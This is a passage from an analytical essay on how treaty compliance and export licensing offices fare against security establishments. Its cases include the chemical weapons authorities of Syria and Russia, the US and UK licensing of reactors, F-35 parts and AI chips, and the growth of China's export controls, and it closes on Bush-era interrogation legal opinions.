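Chemical companies had reason to resist inspections, which could expose trade secrets to rivals, but their trade associations joined the negotiations. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association advised government negotiators through the 1980s. Companies hosted trial inspections, which let both sides learn what inspectors needed to see. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

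They got a treaty they could accept. It has an annex on confidentiality, and according to the OPCW, 127 parties now report having their own laws to protect confidential information. The production ranges and the limits on access to records also protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for inspectors to notice a diversion.

Trade restrictions gave companies another reason to want their governments to join. Parties may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the Convention, and since 2000 they have mostly been unable to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. Schedule 3 exports to these countries require an assurance that the buyer will use the chemicals only for permitted purposes. During the Senate's debate on ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association said that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in sales. The association had an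 interest in giving a high estimate, but the threat was real for companies with customers abroad. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Convention, so the restrictions now affect very little trade.

The same bargain gives little leverage over a weapons laboratory, which has no export customers to lose.

### Syria's two authorities

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It named a national authority under a deputy foreign minister, Faisal Mekdad, and declared weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW supervised the destruction of the declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons.

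OPCW staff took their doubts about the declaration to the Syrian authority. Between 2014 and the end of 2024 they raised 26 issues, of which they considered seven resolved. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities with six chemical agents. According to the OPCW, inspectors asked the authority again in November 2024 about a suspicious chemical they had seen two years earlier at a government research centre, but got no new information.

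Assad fled to Russia the next month. On 15 January 2026, the new government's national authority gave the OPCW's team in Damascus 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, the OPCW (2026) reported. By then the organisation suspected that more than 100 further locations had been part of the program. In May it announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found, and in July it restored Syria's voting rights (Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, and in November Syria's emergencies minister said Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages in total, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

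The government that decided what the authority could hand over had changed, while the treaty and the office's formal duties stayed the same. It isn't clear how much Mekdad's staff knew about the hidden weapons. They may have been like the Soviet diplomats who repeated the tainted-meat story, or like Karpov, who knew the answers were false and delivered them anyway. Either way, the office served for eleven years as an official channel for the program's answers.

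### Russia files on time

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later somebody put a Novichok nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury, England. Britain blames Russian operatives. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* also holds Russia responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020, and says it is highly likely that the toxin epibatidine killed him in 2024. Russia denies these accusations.

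Russia's national authority is its Ministry of Industry and Trade. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that Russia was one of only 72 parties to submit their 2025 declarations by the deadline. It also lists 24 states with planned activity at Schedule 1 facilities in 2026, including Britain, China, Iran and the United States but not Russia.

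If Britain is right, some Russian agency has been making or keeping undeclared nerve agents. A trade ministry official could still sign the declaration forms in good faith, because no chemical company had told him anything false. Factories report chemicals in tonnes, so their reports are unlikely to reveal the few grams at most that an assassin needs.

The schedules were also out of date. The Novichok agents were not on them until June 2020, after the parties had adopted two sets of additions, one of them proposed by Russia. Five years later, 82 parties had told the OPCW that the change was in effect in their national law. Epibatidine is still not on a schedule. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but routine reporting is unlikely to mention an unlisted one.

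The Ukraine war bears more directly on our gas drone. According to the OPCW, two laboratories found the irritant CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench in 2024. A Ukrainian report of November 2026 concludes that Russian forces use such agents on the battlefield, and Britain says OPCW staff have confirmed that the report's methods meet OPCW standards. States must declare their riot control agents, and 137 have said that they possess some. But the declaration names only the chemical, not the quantity or who holds it, so a government could move CS cartridges from the police to the army and its declaration would still be accurate.

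### Did the civilian office fail?

It is hard to say that the Syrian or Russian authority failed at its job if nobody had asked it to look inside a security service. The Convention relies on inspections for that work. According to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, routine inspections cover declared military and industrial sites. If a party suspects a site anywhere else in another party's territory, it can request a challenge inspection, which the other party has no right to refuse. As far as is publicly known, no government has ever requested one.

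The routine system covers military laboratories that a state chooses to declare. Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 2024, a much higher rate than for factories, and some of these facilities do defensive research for armed forces. States must also send the OPCW yearly information on their programs for protection against chemical weapons. So a national authority may know a good deal about the military's open work. It understands industrial chemistry and, where the law is complete, has legal power over companies, but it usually lacks access to secret programs and couldn't stop one if it found it.

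Defenders of the system reply that factory reporting is meant to make it harder to divert chemicals from civilian plants. An army needs tonnes of ingredients to fight with sarin, and the chemical industry is the easiest place to get them. Britain admitted in 2014 that its companies had sold Syria chemicals in the 1980s that were probably used to make sarin. Under the Convention, the exporting and importing countries both report trade in scheduled chemicals above set amounts, so comparing their figures can reveal a large purchase that the buyer hid. A government can still build secret plants, as Assad's did, but that costs more and gives foreign intelligence agencies more to find.

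This argument is convincing for large programs and isn't meant to cover assassinations, but it depends on the figures being good enough to compare. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and the exporting and importing states' declarations disagreed in 567 of them. Most of those mismatches are probably clerical, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. With several hundred such errors, it would be hard to pick out an importer who was deliberately hiding a few tonnes.

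## Who wins when security interests and licensing rules collide? Export control agencies

An export licensing agency can refuse a sale before the goods ship, while the OPCW compares countries' chemical trade figures months after a shipment arrives. Licensing is therefore a good place to look for offices that win arguments against a security establishment.

### Four regimes without a treaty

Many of the goods that need a license come from lists kept by four export control regimes.

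| Regime | Began | Concern | Examples of listed goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear weapons | Centrifuge parts, very strong steel |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | Thiodiglycol, corrosion-resistant reactors |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could deliver such weapons | Rocket engines, guidance systems |
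| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Build-ups of conventional arms | Tanks, night-vision equipment, some electronics |

None of them is a treaty. Members agree on the lists by consensus, so one government can block a new entry. Russia belongs to all of these groups except the Australia Group, and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 the Wassenaar Arrangement had great trouble updating its lists. In 2024 the United States, Britain and several allies put quantum computers and some chip-making equipment on their national lists without waiting for it. (China, which runs its own licensing system, belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.)

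The export control regimes have no inspectors, and each member decides its own export license applications. An Australia Group member that refuses a sale tells the others, who are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale but can still approve it afterward.

British licensing policy reflects this weaker status. Its first criterion, which Males and Steyn (2025) quote in a High Court judgment on arms exports, rules out licenses inconsistent with Britain's "obligations" under the Chemical Weapons Convention and other treaties. For the regimes, it uses the word "commitments".

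### A reactor for Vietnam

Suppose an American firm wants to sell a 5,000-litre glass-lined reactor to a drug company in Vietnam. Glass resists corrosion, which is useful for making both medicines and nerve agents. The Australia Group therefore lists reactors between 100 and 20,000 litres if the surfaces that touch the chemicals are made of glass, titanium or certain other resistant materials.

That entry binds nobody until a government copies it into national law. The US Commerce Department lists it as 2B350 on its control list, and Britain uses the same number. The American firm could normally ship the reactor to Germany without a license because Germany belongs to the Australia Group, but its compliance staff have to apply for one to ship to Vietnam, which isn't a member.

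A licensing officer at Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has to judge whether the sale would make a "material contribution" to chemical weapons. She would want to know whether the factory exists, whether its products need such a reactor and whether another country has turned the buyer down. She might approve the sale on condition that the buyer doesn't resell the reactor and lets American officials visit.

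BIS approves most export license applications. It handled 37,943 in fiscal year 2023, took 38 days on average and denied 2 percent, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The low denial rate is hard to interpret because exporters may not apply for licenses they expect to be refused, and a license with strict conditions counts as an approval.

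### Four departments and a deadline

Other departments have a say in the Commerce Department's licensing decisions. Under a 1995 executive order, Commerce has nine days to act on an application or refer it to the State, Defense and Energy Departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and Commerce may treat silence as consent.

If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, from Commerce, decides after hearing the others. A department that loses has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. The next appeal is to a board of cabinet secretaries, and the last is to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, but some delays don't count, such as waiting for the exporter to answer questions.

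This division lets people with different reasons for caution object. Commerce also promotes American business, so its officials hear more than the others about lost sales. The State Department represents the United States in the regimes, and its reviewer may know that another member has already refused the Vietnamese buyer. The Energy Department's reviewers know what goes into a nuclear weapon. Defense officials may want to arm an ally or to keep a technology from a rival, so they may argue for or against a license.

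An objecting department can't block the reactor sale indefinitely, but it can require more senior officials to approve it. Appeals depend, though, on reviewers hearing about the case and talking to one another. In 2025, unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that BIS staff struggled to get permission from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's office to attend meetings with other agencies.

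In Britain, a single minister, the business secretary, makes the final decision. A cross-departmental team, the Export Control Joint Unit, assesses applications, and the foreign and defence secretaries advise. Disagreements among them therefore go through fewer formal stages before the business secretary settles them.

### F-35 parts for Israel

On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Joint Unit began reviewing every existing license for military exports to Israel. Another group of officials gathered reports from aid organisations, journalists and the Israeli government to assess whether Israel was complying with the law of war. British policy requires ministers to refuse a license if there is a "clear risk" that the goods might be used in a serious violation.

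In June 2024 the Joint Unit still thought the licenses could remain in force. Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain joined in 2014, forbids a state to authorise an export if it knows the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The officials concluded that Britain had no such knowledge. For exports that Article 6 doesn't forbid, Article 7 requires a state to assess the risks, and the officials found no clear risk of serious violations.

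They changed their minds in July, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effect on civilians. They judged that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war, though they still didn't think Britain had the knowledge that Article 6 requires. At the end of August the foreign secretary told the business secretary that a clear risk was "the only conclusion available to him". On 2 September the government suspended 30 licenses, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*.

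The British government exempted parts for the F-35 fighter unless they were identifiably going to Israel. Britain is the second largest supplier to the American-led F-35 program, and many British parts go into a shared pool of spares that Israel can draw on. The defence secretary had advised in July that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 fleet, which would damage NATO and please its adversaries. The foreign secretary, whose own department had found the risk, also recommended the exemption.

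Males and Steyn quote the paper that officials gave the business secretary on 30 August. In it, the officials told him that he could apply the criteria consistently to the F-35, including the rule on clear risk, or decide "to depart from" them. The officials had done what a compliance office should do. They assessed an ally's conduct, reached an unwelcome conclusion and showed the minister exactly where his preferred policy departed from the rules, but he chose that policy anyway.

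Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption in court. In June 2025 the judges, Males and Steyn, refused it permission to bring the case. Parliament had not made the relevant treaty obligations part of domestic law, and the judges thought that decisions about the F-35 belonged to ministers. They also held that they could not test the exemption against the licensing criteria, because the business secretary had not claimed to be applying them.

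The Court of Appeal agreed in November. Dingemans (2025), in *Al-Haq, R (on the application of) v Secretary Of State for Business*, called the business secretary's decision to set aside the policy a finding of fact that the appeal could not overturn. Al-Haq announced the end of its challenge in *Our Legal Challenge Against the UK’s Licensing of Weapons to Israel Concludes* (2025). The result is a little strange, since a minister who openly departs from his criteria may be safer in court than one who makes a mistake applying them.

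In *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* (2025), Campaign Against Arms Trade objected that the government could name no upper limit to the crimes it would tolerate. The judgment gives this complaint some support, because Dingemans accepted that a minister could think the need to supply F-35 parts would outweigh the risk of violations, however large. If so, better evidence about Gaza could not have changed the F-35 decision, and the officials' careful assessment mattered only for the other licenses.

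Those other licenses are some evidence that the rules mattered, because Britain suspended sales to a friendly government during a war. But the foreign secretary told parliament that British industry supplied less than 1 percent of Israel's arms. By Legro's standard, the F-35 was the better test, because the defense ministry badly wanted to keep supplying it.

### AI chips for China

The United States imposed its limits on selling AI chips to China on its own in October 2022, not as part of an international export control regime, and tightened them a year later. The case therefore shows how licensing officials behave when a president changes his mind, but not whether they would defend an international agreement against him.

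In July 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. More than two weeks later BIS had issued none. Thousands of other applications were waiting, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. BIS had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, and some people said its leaders had pushed out experts. The Commerce Department replied that it would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions. Some of the delay may have been deliberate caution, but the backlog also included applications to export sensors and radars to Latin America.

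President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*, BIS carried out his decision. In January 2026 the agency published a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for qualifying applications.

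BIS then had to decide who could buy the chips and how many. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell, which suggests restraint unless they had asked for more than they expected to get. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

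According to Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, Kessler sent him a draft of the conditions for the sales in early 2026. Teter shared it with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, Teter presented the companies' position on a call with several US agencies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published this account in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

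Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department defends such consultation as longstanding practice. It makes sense to ask an exporter whether a condition is workable. It is more awkward when the exporter brings the views of the buyers the condition is meant to restrain. It isn't clear whether Commerce accepted their edits.

Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there despite the approvals.

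### Staff, smuggling and the latest rules

BIS enforces the rules as well as issuing licenses, and former officials say enforcement suffered too. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that Commerce added no company to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, for a year after 9 October 2025. The last gap that long was in 2008. CBS News also cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The middle of that range is comparable to the total BIS had approved by May.

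Four unnamed people told CBS News that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler had obstructed dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips, and that frustrated officers began sending cases to the FBI (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Lutnick's spokesman called the allegation that he interfered "completely false". If the sources' account is right, some cases continued after the Commerce Department dropped them because another agency also had authority to pursue them.

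It did less for the Treasury, which doesn't review licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted export controls on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that Commerce was in charge. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Commerce blacklisted the company only in November 2026, after Congress had begun asking questions, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

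The Straits Times cites people familiar with BIS who said the agency had lost experienced career staff over the previous two years, causing bottlenecks. BIS rejected their description of mismanagement and said it was normal to control the flow of information in national security work. Public accounts give no reliable headcount.

The U.S. government also tightened some rules in November. Chinese companies now need its approval to have foreign factories such as TSMC's make advanced chips for them, and they face restrictions on using AI chips in overseas data centers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments while they waited for licenses. Bessent said no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed. In early December, then, Nvidia could still legally sell H200s to China under license,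 but it was not selling any there.

### A breach or a policy choice?

Licensers in both countries appear to have handled ordinary cases by the rules and given way when ministers or the president decided that the stakes were high. The evidence that they gave way is stronger, because outsiders cannot easily check thousands of routine approvals. By 2025, BIS was struggling to process routine applications at all.

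Defenders of the two governments would say that nobody gave way, because the rules leave such decisions to elected leaders. The statement introducing Britain's criteria allowed for exceptions announced to parliament. The American appeals process ends with the president. Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to consider peace and security, and it forbids an export only when the risk of harm is "overriding". Leaders may also have good reasons to allow an export. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes this as the strongest argument for allowing sales.

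Under domestic law, this defense is mostly right about Britain, but it doesn't settle whether Britain broke its treaties, which the courts declined to decide. The American case is less clear, because the 2018 Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees in connection with license applications, and the 25 percent payment looks much like such a fee. But Trump was free to loosen a national control that no regime had required.

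Britain was also more open about its exception than the United States. Its business secretary announced the F-35 exemption on the day he decided it and gave a reason that critics could attack. Trump announced his H200 policy too, but license records are normally confidential, so the public learned how many chips BIS had approved, and for whom, only when the House committee's chairman used his legal power to publish the figures in November 2026.

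Some members of Congress want more than disclosure. A bill called the AI Overwatch Act would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licenses for countries such as China. But a president can veto a resolution against an arms sale, and Congress has never stopped a sale that way.

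## China's arms control and export control offices since the 1990s

In the early 1980s, the Chinese official who approved a nuclear export usually worked for the organisation selling it. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros, 2005) explains that the Ministry of Nuclear Industry made these decisions for its own trading companies as part of its yearly plan. Over the next two decades, China built licensing offices, a chemical weapons authority and an arms control department. Unlike the British and American cases, China's record therefore allows a comparison of a government's conduct before and after it had such offices.

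Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms gave Chinese nuclear and aerospace companies strong reasons to export, because they had to earn much of their own money and foreign sales kept their factories open. In 1982 a Chinese shipment of heavy water, a reactor coolant, went through an international broker to the nuclear weapons program of India, a regional rival. An office that checked the final buyer might have stopped that sale, but it could not have stopped China from giving Pakistan a nuclear weapon design at about the same time. Medeiros treats that transfer as a policy decision, presumably by China's most senior leaders.

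### Ring magnets for Pakistan

In 1992 China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose nuclear-armed members promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. China still had no public rules on exporting nuclear equipment. Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, which support the spinning cylinders in uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Senator Larry Pressler (1996), in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, cited a press report of 5,000 magnets. The order was worth only $70,000, according to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*, and the seller was a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation, which had been the Ministry of Nuclear Industry until 1993.

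The State Department learned of the sale in December 1995 and approached the corporation the next month, according to the Hoover Institution. *Chinese proliferation to Pakistan?* (Nuclear Monitor, 1996) reports that the Chinese government said it had not known about the deal. The denial is plausible for the foreign ministry. Nuclear companies had begun to consult it about pending sales, but it seldom had the most influence, and nobody had to tell it about a small order for magnets. Public accounts don't establish what its diplomats knew. The denial is harder to believe for the government as a whole, since the seller's parent had recently been a ministry. China also benefited from the denial, which kept the United States from imposing sanctions, according to Nuclear Monitor.

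President Clinton's administration also had to consider American companies that did business in China. After four months of often bitter talks, the State Department announced a settlement on 10 May 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, China admitted nothing but promised not to sell such equipment again or help any "unsafeguarded" nuclear facility, meaning one that international inspectors don't monitor. In return, Washington withheld sanctions that American law would otherwise have required. A foreign ministry spokesman then repeated the pledge, according to a news report archived by ibiblio, so the diplomats were now publicly answerable for what the nuclear companies did. In October the *Washington Times* reported that China had secretly sold Pakistan more nuclear equipment.

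China turned the promise into rules over the next two years. It issued an internal circular on nuclear exports in May 1997, public regulations that September, and regulations on dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in June 1998. Both sets of regulations used the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. The United States had made nuclear export rules a condition for activating a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation, and the September rules came shortly before a summit between the two presidents. Washington had therefore used both a threat and a reward, but Chinese officials also told Medeiros that they had learned from the affair how inadequate their internal controls were.

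### Who decides, and where the military sits

China began regulating chemical exports before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets out detailed export duties. It issued regulations in December 1995 and a supplement in March 1997, a month before ratification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is vaguer about export controls, and China took more than five years after joining it to regulate nuclear equipment. Medeiros concludes that the more specific a treaty was about export controls, the more readily China adopted them. Legro found that specific wording did little to restrain German submarines, so it may be more useful for writing regulations than for getting commanders to follow rules.

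The foreign ministry set up its arms control department in 1997, according to Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. Then, within a few months in 2002, China issued a broad set of controls on weapons-related goods, as Lieggi (2010) describes. These included its first public rules and control list for missile technology. By 2005 the office that decided on a sale depended on the goods:

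| Goods | Lead office in 2005 | Others with a role |
|---|---|---|
| Most dual-use goods | Commerce ministry | Foreign ministry, outside technical experts |
| Nuclear materials and reactor equipment | China Atomic Energy Agency | Commerce and foreign ministries |
| Chemicals listed in the Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Office | The State Council (China's cabinet), for the two most sensitive schedules |
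| Conventional arms and complete missiles | Commission on Science, Technology, and Industry for National Defense | The armed forces, in some cases |

A Chinese firm that wanted to sell Pakistan a gyroscope suitable for both airliners and missiles would apply to the commerce ministry. If it wanted to sell a whole missile, it would apply to the defense industry commission, and the commerce ministry would play no part. The defense industry commission was also responsible for promoting the arms makers whose sales it licensed. It had to consult other departments and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, only about "important" exports, a term the regulations didn't define.

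The army's armaments department gave an opinion when a sale might compromise one of its own capabilities. It also licensed some arms companies itself, for unclear "historical reasons".

The commerce ministry also promoted exports, as its American counterpart does, so it too had a conflict of interest. Its division for sensitive exports had eight to ten employees, many of them recent graduates. Foreign ministry officials advised on how a sale would affect China's commitments and foreign relations. In urgent cases they could send "red letter documents" barring companies from exporting certain goods, even unlisted ones. They also advised companies to drop some sales that Chinese rules allowed, because Washington might impose sanctions on the seller.

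Enforcement was the weakest part of China's export controls. By April 2005 China had announced penalties in only two cases. Commerce officials seemed unwilling to investigate large state-owned companies, and they relied heavily on foreign intelligence to find violations, which suggests they had poor access to Chinese companies. In 2003, for example, China acted on an American tip when it stopped a shipment to North Korea of a chemical used to extract plutonium.

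China has since abolished the defense industry commission, in 2008, and the army's armaments department, in 2016, and passed most of their work to successors. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, divides responsibility between departments of the State Council and of the Central Military Commission, so the military keeps its own legal role. In December 2024, regulations on dual-use goods replaced the separate nuclear, missile, biological and chemical rules. The commerce ministry administers the new regulations, which came with a single control list.

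### What changed in China's exports

Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, compares China's exports over two decades. In the early 1980s, Chinese firms sold nuclear equipment and materials to Latin America, Africa and South Asia without international safeguards. By the early 2000s, their nuclear exports were few, dual-use and under safeguards. Missile exports had also narrowed to dual-use assistance for a few countries, but it still substantially aided programs in Pakistan and Iran.

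The American government found in 1991 and again in 1993 that China had violated the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines by sending missile parts to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In November 2000, China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States imposed sanctions in September 2001 after China apparently broke that promise with transfers to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

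China's record on nuclear exports therefore improved more than its record on missile exports. This fits the idea that offices and rules matter, because the missile rules came last. But leaders may have delayed those rules because they were less willing to give up missile sales, and that reluctance would explain both the delay and the weaker record.

Medeiros argues that American incentives and threats played a significant and lasting role. He adds three internal conditions: how far China accepted a particular norm, whether its bureaucracy could carry out its promises, and what else its leaders wanted from foreign policy. He returned to the subject in his book *Reluctant Restraint* (2007).

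Gill and Medeiros found that pressure from many countries contributed to China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. After France's last test that January, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grants, and three Central Asian neighbors had protested. China's weapons scientists had deep reservations about the treaty, which would restrict their work on new warheads. The leadership signed anyway, largely to help the country's image, though it may also have expected some long-term gain in security. The signing is stronger evidence of restraint than the chemical regulations, because part of the security establishment wanted to keep testing.

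In "Learning versus Adaptation" (1996), Alastair Iain Johnston asks whether China's arms control decisions reflect a change in its leaders' beliefs. He distinguishes learning, in which leaders change their view of what makes their country secure, from adaptation, in which they change tactics to pursue the same goals. He concludes that China had mostly adapted, since it could join many agreements and improve its image with little effect on its military power. Wendy Frieman's "New Members of the Club" (1996) covers China's entry into arms control agreements between 1980 and 1995. Both articles were published too early to test whether the later export rules changed what Chinese companies sold.

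### Pressure or specialists?

American pressure is one explanation for the changes. The other is a growing community of Chinese officials, scientists, officers and academics who worked on arms control and argued for it within China. Fudan University in Shanghai started the first academic program on the subject, and some of its graduates joined the commerce and foreign ministries. These specialists taught companies why the rules existed and studied how foreign systems worked.

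The two explanations overlap, because Medeiros argues that American diplomacy helped create this community. An official who spent years answering the Americans' complaints about magnets would have learned much about nuclear exports and might have come to share some of their concern. The best evidence for separating the explanations comes from cases in which pressure and expert opinion favored different policies.

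China's policy on missile exports supports the first explanation. China resisted issuing missile export rules for years and linked them to American arms sales to Taiwan. If specialists had convinced the leadership that selling missile technology was dangerous for China, the policy should have depended less on relations with Washington. China also did not report its arms trade for 1997 and 1998 to a United Nations register, in protest because the United States had listed American exports to Taiwan there. Officials who saw such reports as useful for China's security would have had less reason to stop filing them.

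Even Chinese nonproliferation specialists long disliked the supplier groups that control dual-use goods, seeing them as cartels without an international mandate, so expert opinion can't explain China's first steps toward adopting the groups' lists. In 1998, at a summit with the United States, China added ten chemicals from the Australia Group's list to its export controls. By 2004 it had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tried unsuccessfully to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. Medeiros finds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Chinese officials increasingly thought that stopping proliferation served China's own security, so these later steps look more like a result of learning.

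On this evidence, foreign pressure probably explains the timing of China's actions better than the specialists do. The specialists and officials probably better explain whether the rules worked afterwards, since someone had to know which magnets belonged on a control list and how to explain it to a factory manager. The evidence for their influence is weaker than the evidence for foreign pressure, though, partly because much of it comes from interviews with them, and they have reason to think their arguments mattered.

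China's relations with Washington have become much worse since 2018, which offers another test. If American pressure alone had kept these offices going, China might have let them decline. Instead, it gave them a stronger law, though it had also found a new use for them.

### Licenses as leverage

The 2020 law allows China to retaliate against countries that it thinks abuse export controls against it. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earth metals and certain magnets made with them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers use these magnets. The commerce ministry cited national security and China's nonproliferation obligations. In October it said it would extend the controls to some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, it suspended the extension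 for a year. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military.

Export licensing can serve both arms control and trade policy, because the skills an office uses to trace sensitive goods to their final users also help it cut off supplies to a rival's factories. A rare earth magnet can go into a missile, so a license requirement may be reasonable even when its timing is political. But when Beijing refuses a license, outsiders now have more trouble telling whether the official was worried about weapons or tariffs.

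In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which opposes the use of export controls "as a tool for decoupling", meaning the separation of economies for political reasons. It also criticises "a certain country", plainly the United States, for withdrawing from arms control treaties.

### Two accounts of compliance

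The white paper presents China as strictly fulfilling its treaty obligations. Its most easily checked evidence is that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China says no other party has received more. These figures show that the chemical weapons authority does a great deal of routine work, though only at declared sites.

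American officials give a different account. The State Department has said for several years that it cannot certify China's compliance with the Convention, because of Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents that could have military uses. In February 2026 DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear explosive test in June 2020. China denied it. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's sensors said they detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time, though they could miss a very small explosion. The American government may have better evidence that it won't publish, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

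Secrecy also obscures older cases. The American findings of 1991 and 1993 covered only missile components, while Iran Watch says that China sold Pakistan the M-11 missile itself. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, notes that the 2025 white paper may disappoint readers who wanted more detail on the nuclear arsenal.

For biological weapons, the white paper describes a coordinating group that includes the foreign, defense, science and health ministries, with the foreign ministry as the contact point for other governments. It doesn't explain whether the diplomats may ask what a military laboratory is doing or visit one, which Soviet diplomats had no right to do.

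Export licensing should be easier to judge, because China could publish the number of applications, refusals and penalties without revealing much about its weapons. Medeiros found almost no such figures in 2005 and had to rely largely on interviews and anecdotes to assess how the system worked.

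## What happens when leaders go around their lawyers

A leader who expects his lawyers to object can keep a plan from them or find a more senior lawyer to overrule them. George W. Bush's administration did both after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it wanted to interrogate prisoners by methods that the Convention against Torture and the Geneva Conventions seemed to forbid. American criminal law repeated the main terms of both treaties, so by Fisher's reasoning the plan should have met resistance from the people who had to carry it out.

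### Who saw the interrogation opinions

State Department lawyers at first took part in the debate over how to treat prisoners. In January 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Geneva Conventions did not protect prisoners from al-Qaeda or the Taliban. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, replied that the analysis was seriously flawed, and Secretary of State Colin Powell asked President George W. Bush to reconsider. Bush mostly sided with the Justice Department. When the CIA asked that summer whether it could waterboard a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, the officials handling the question did not consult Taft. A 2003 CIA message, which a Senate inquiry later published, described White House worries that Powell would "blow his stack" if anyone briefed him.

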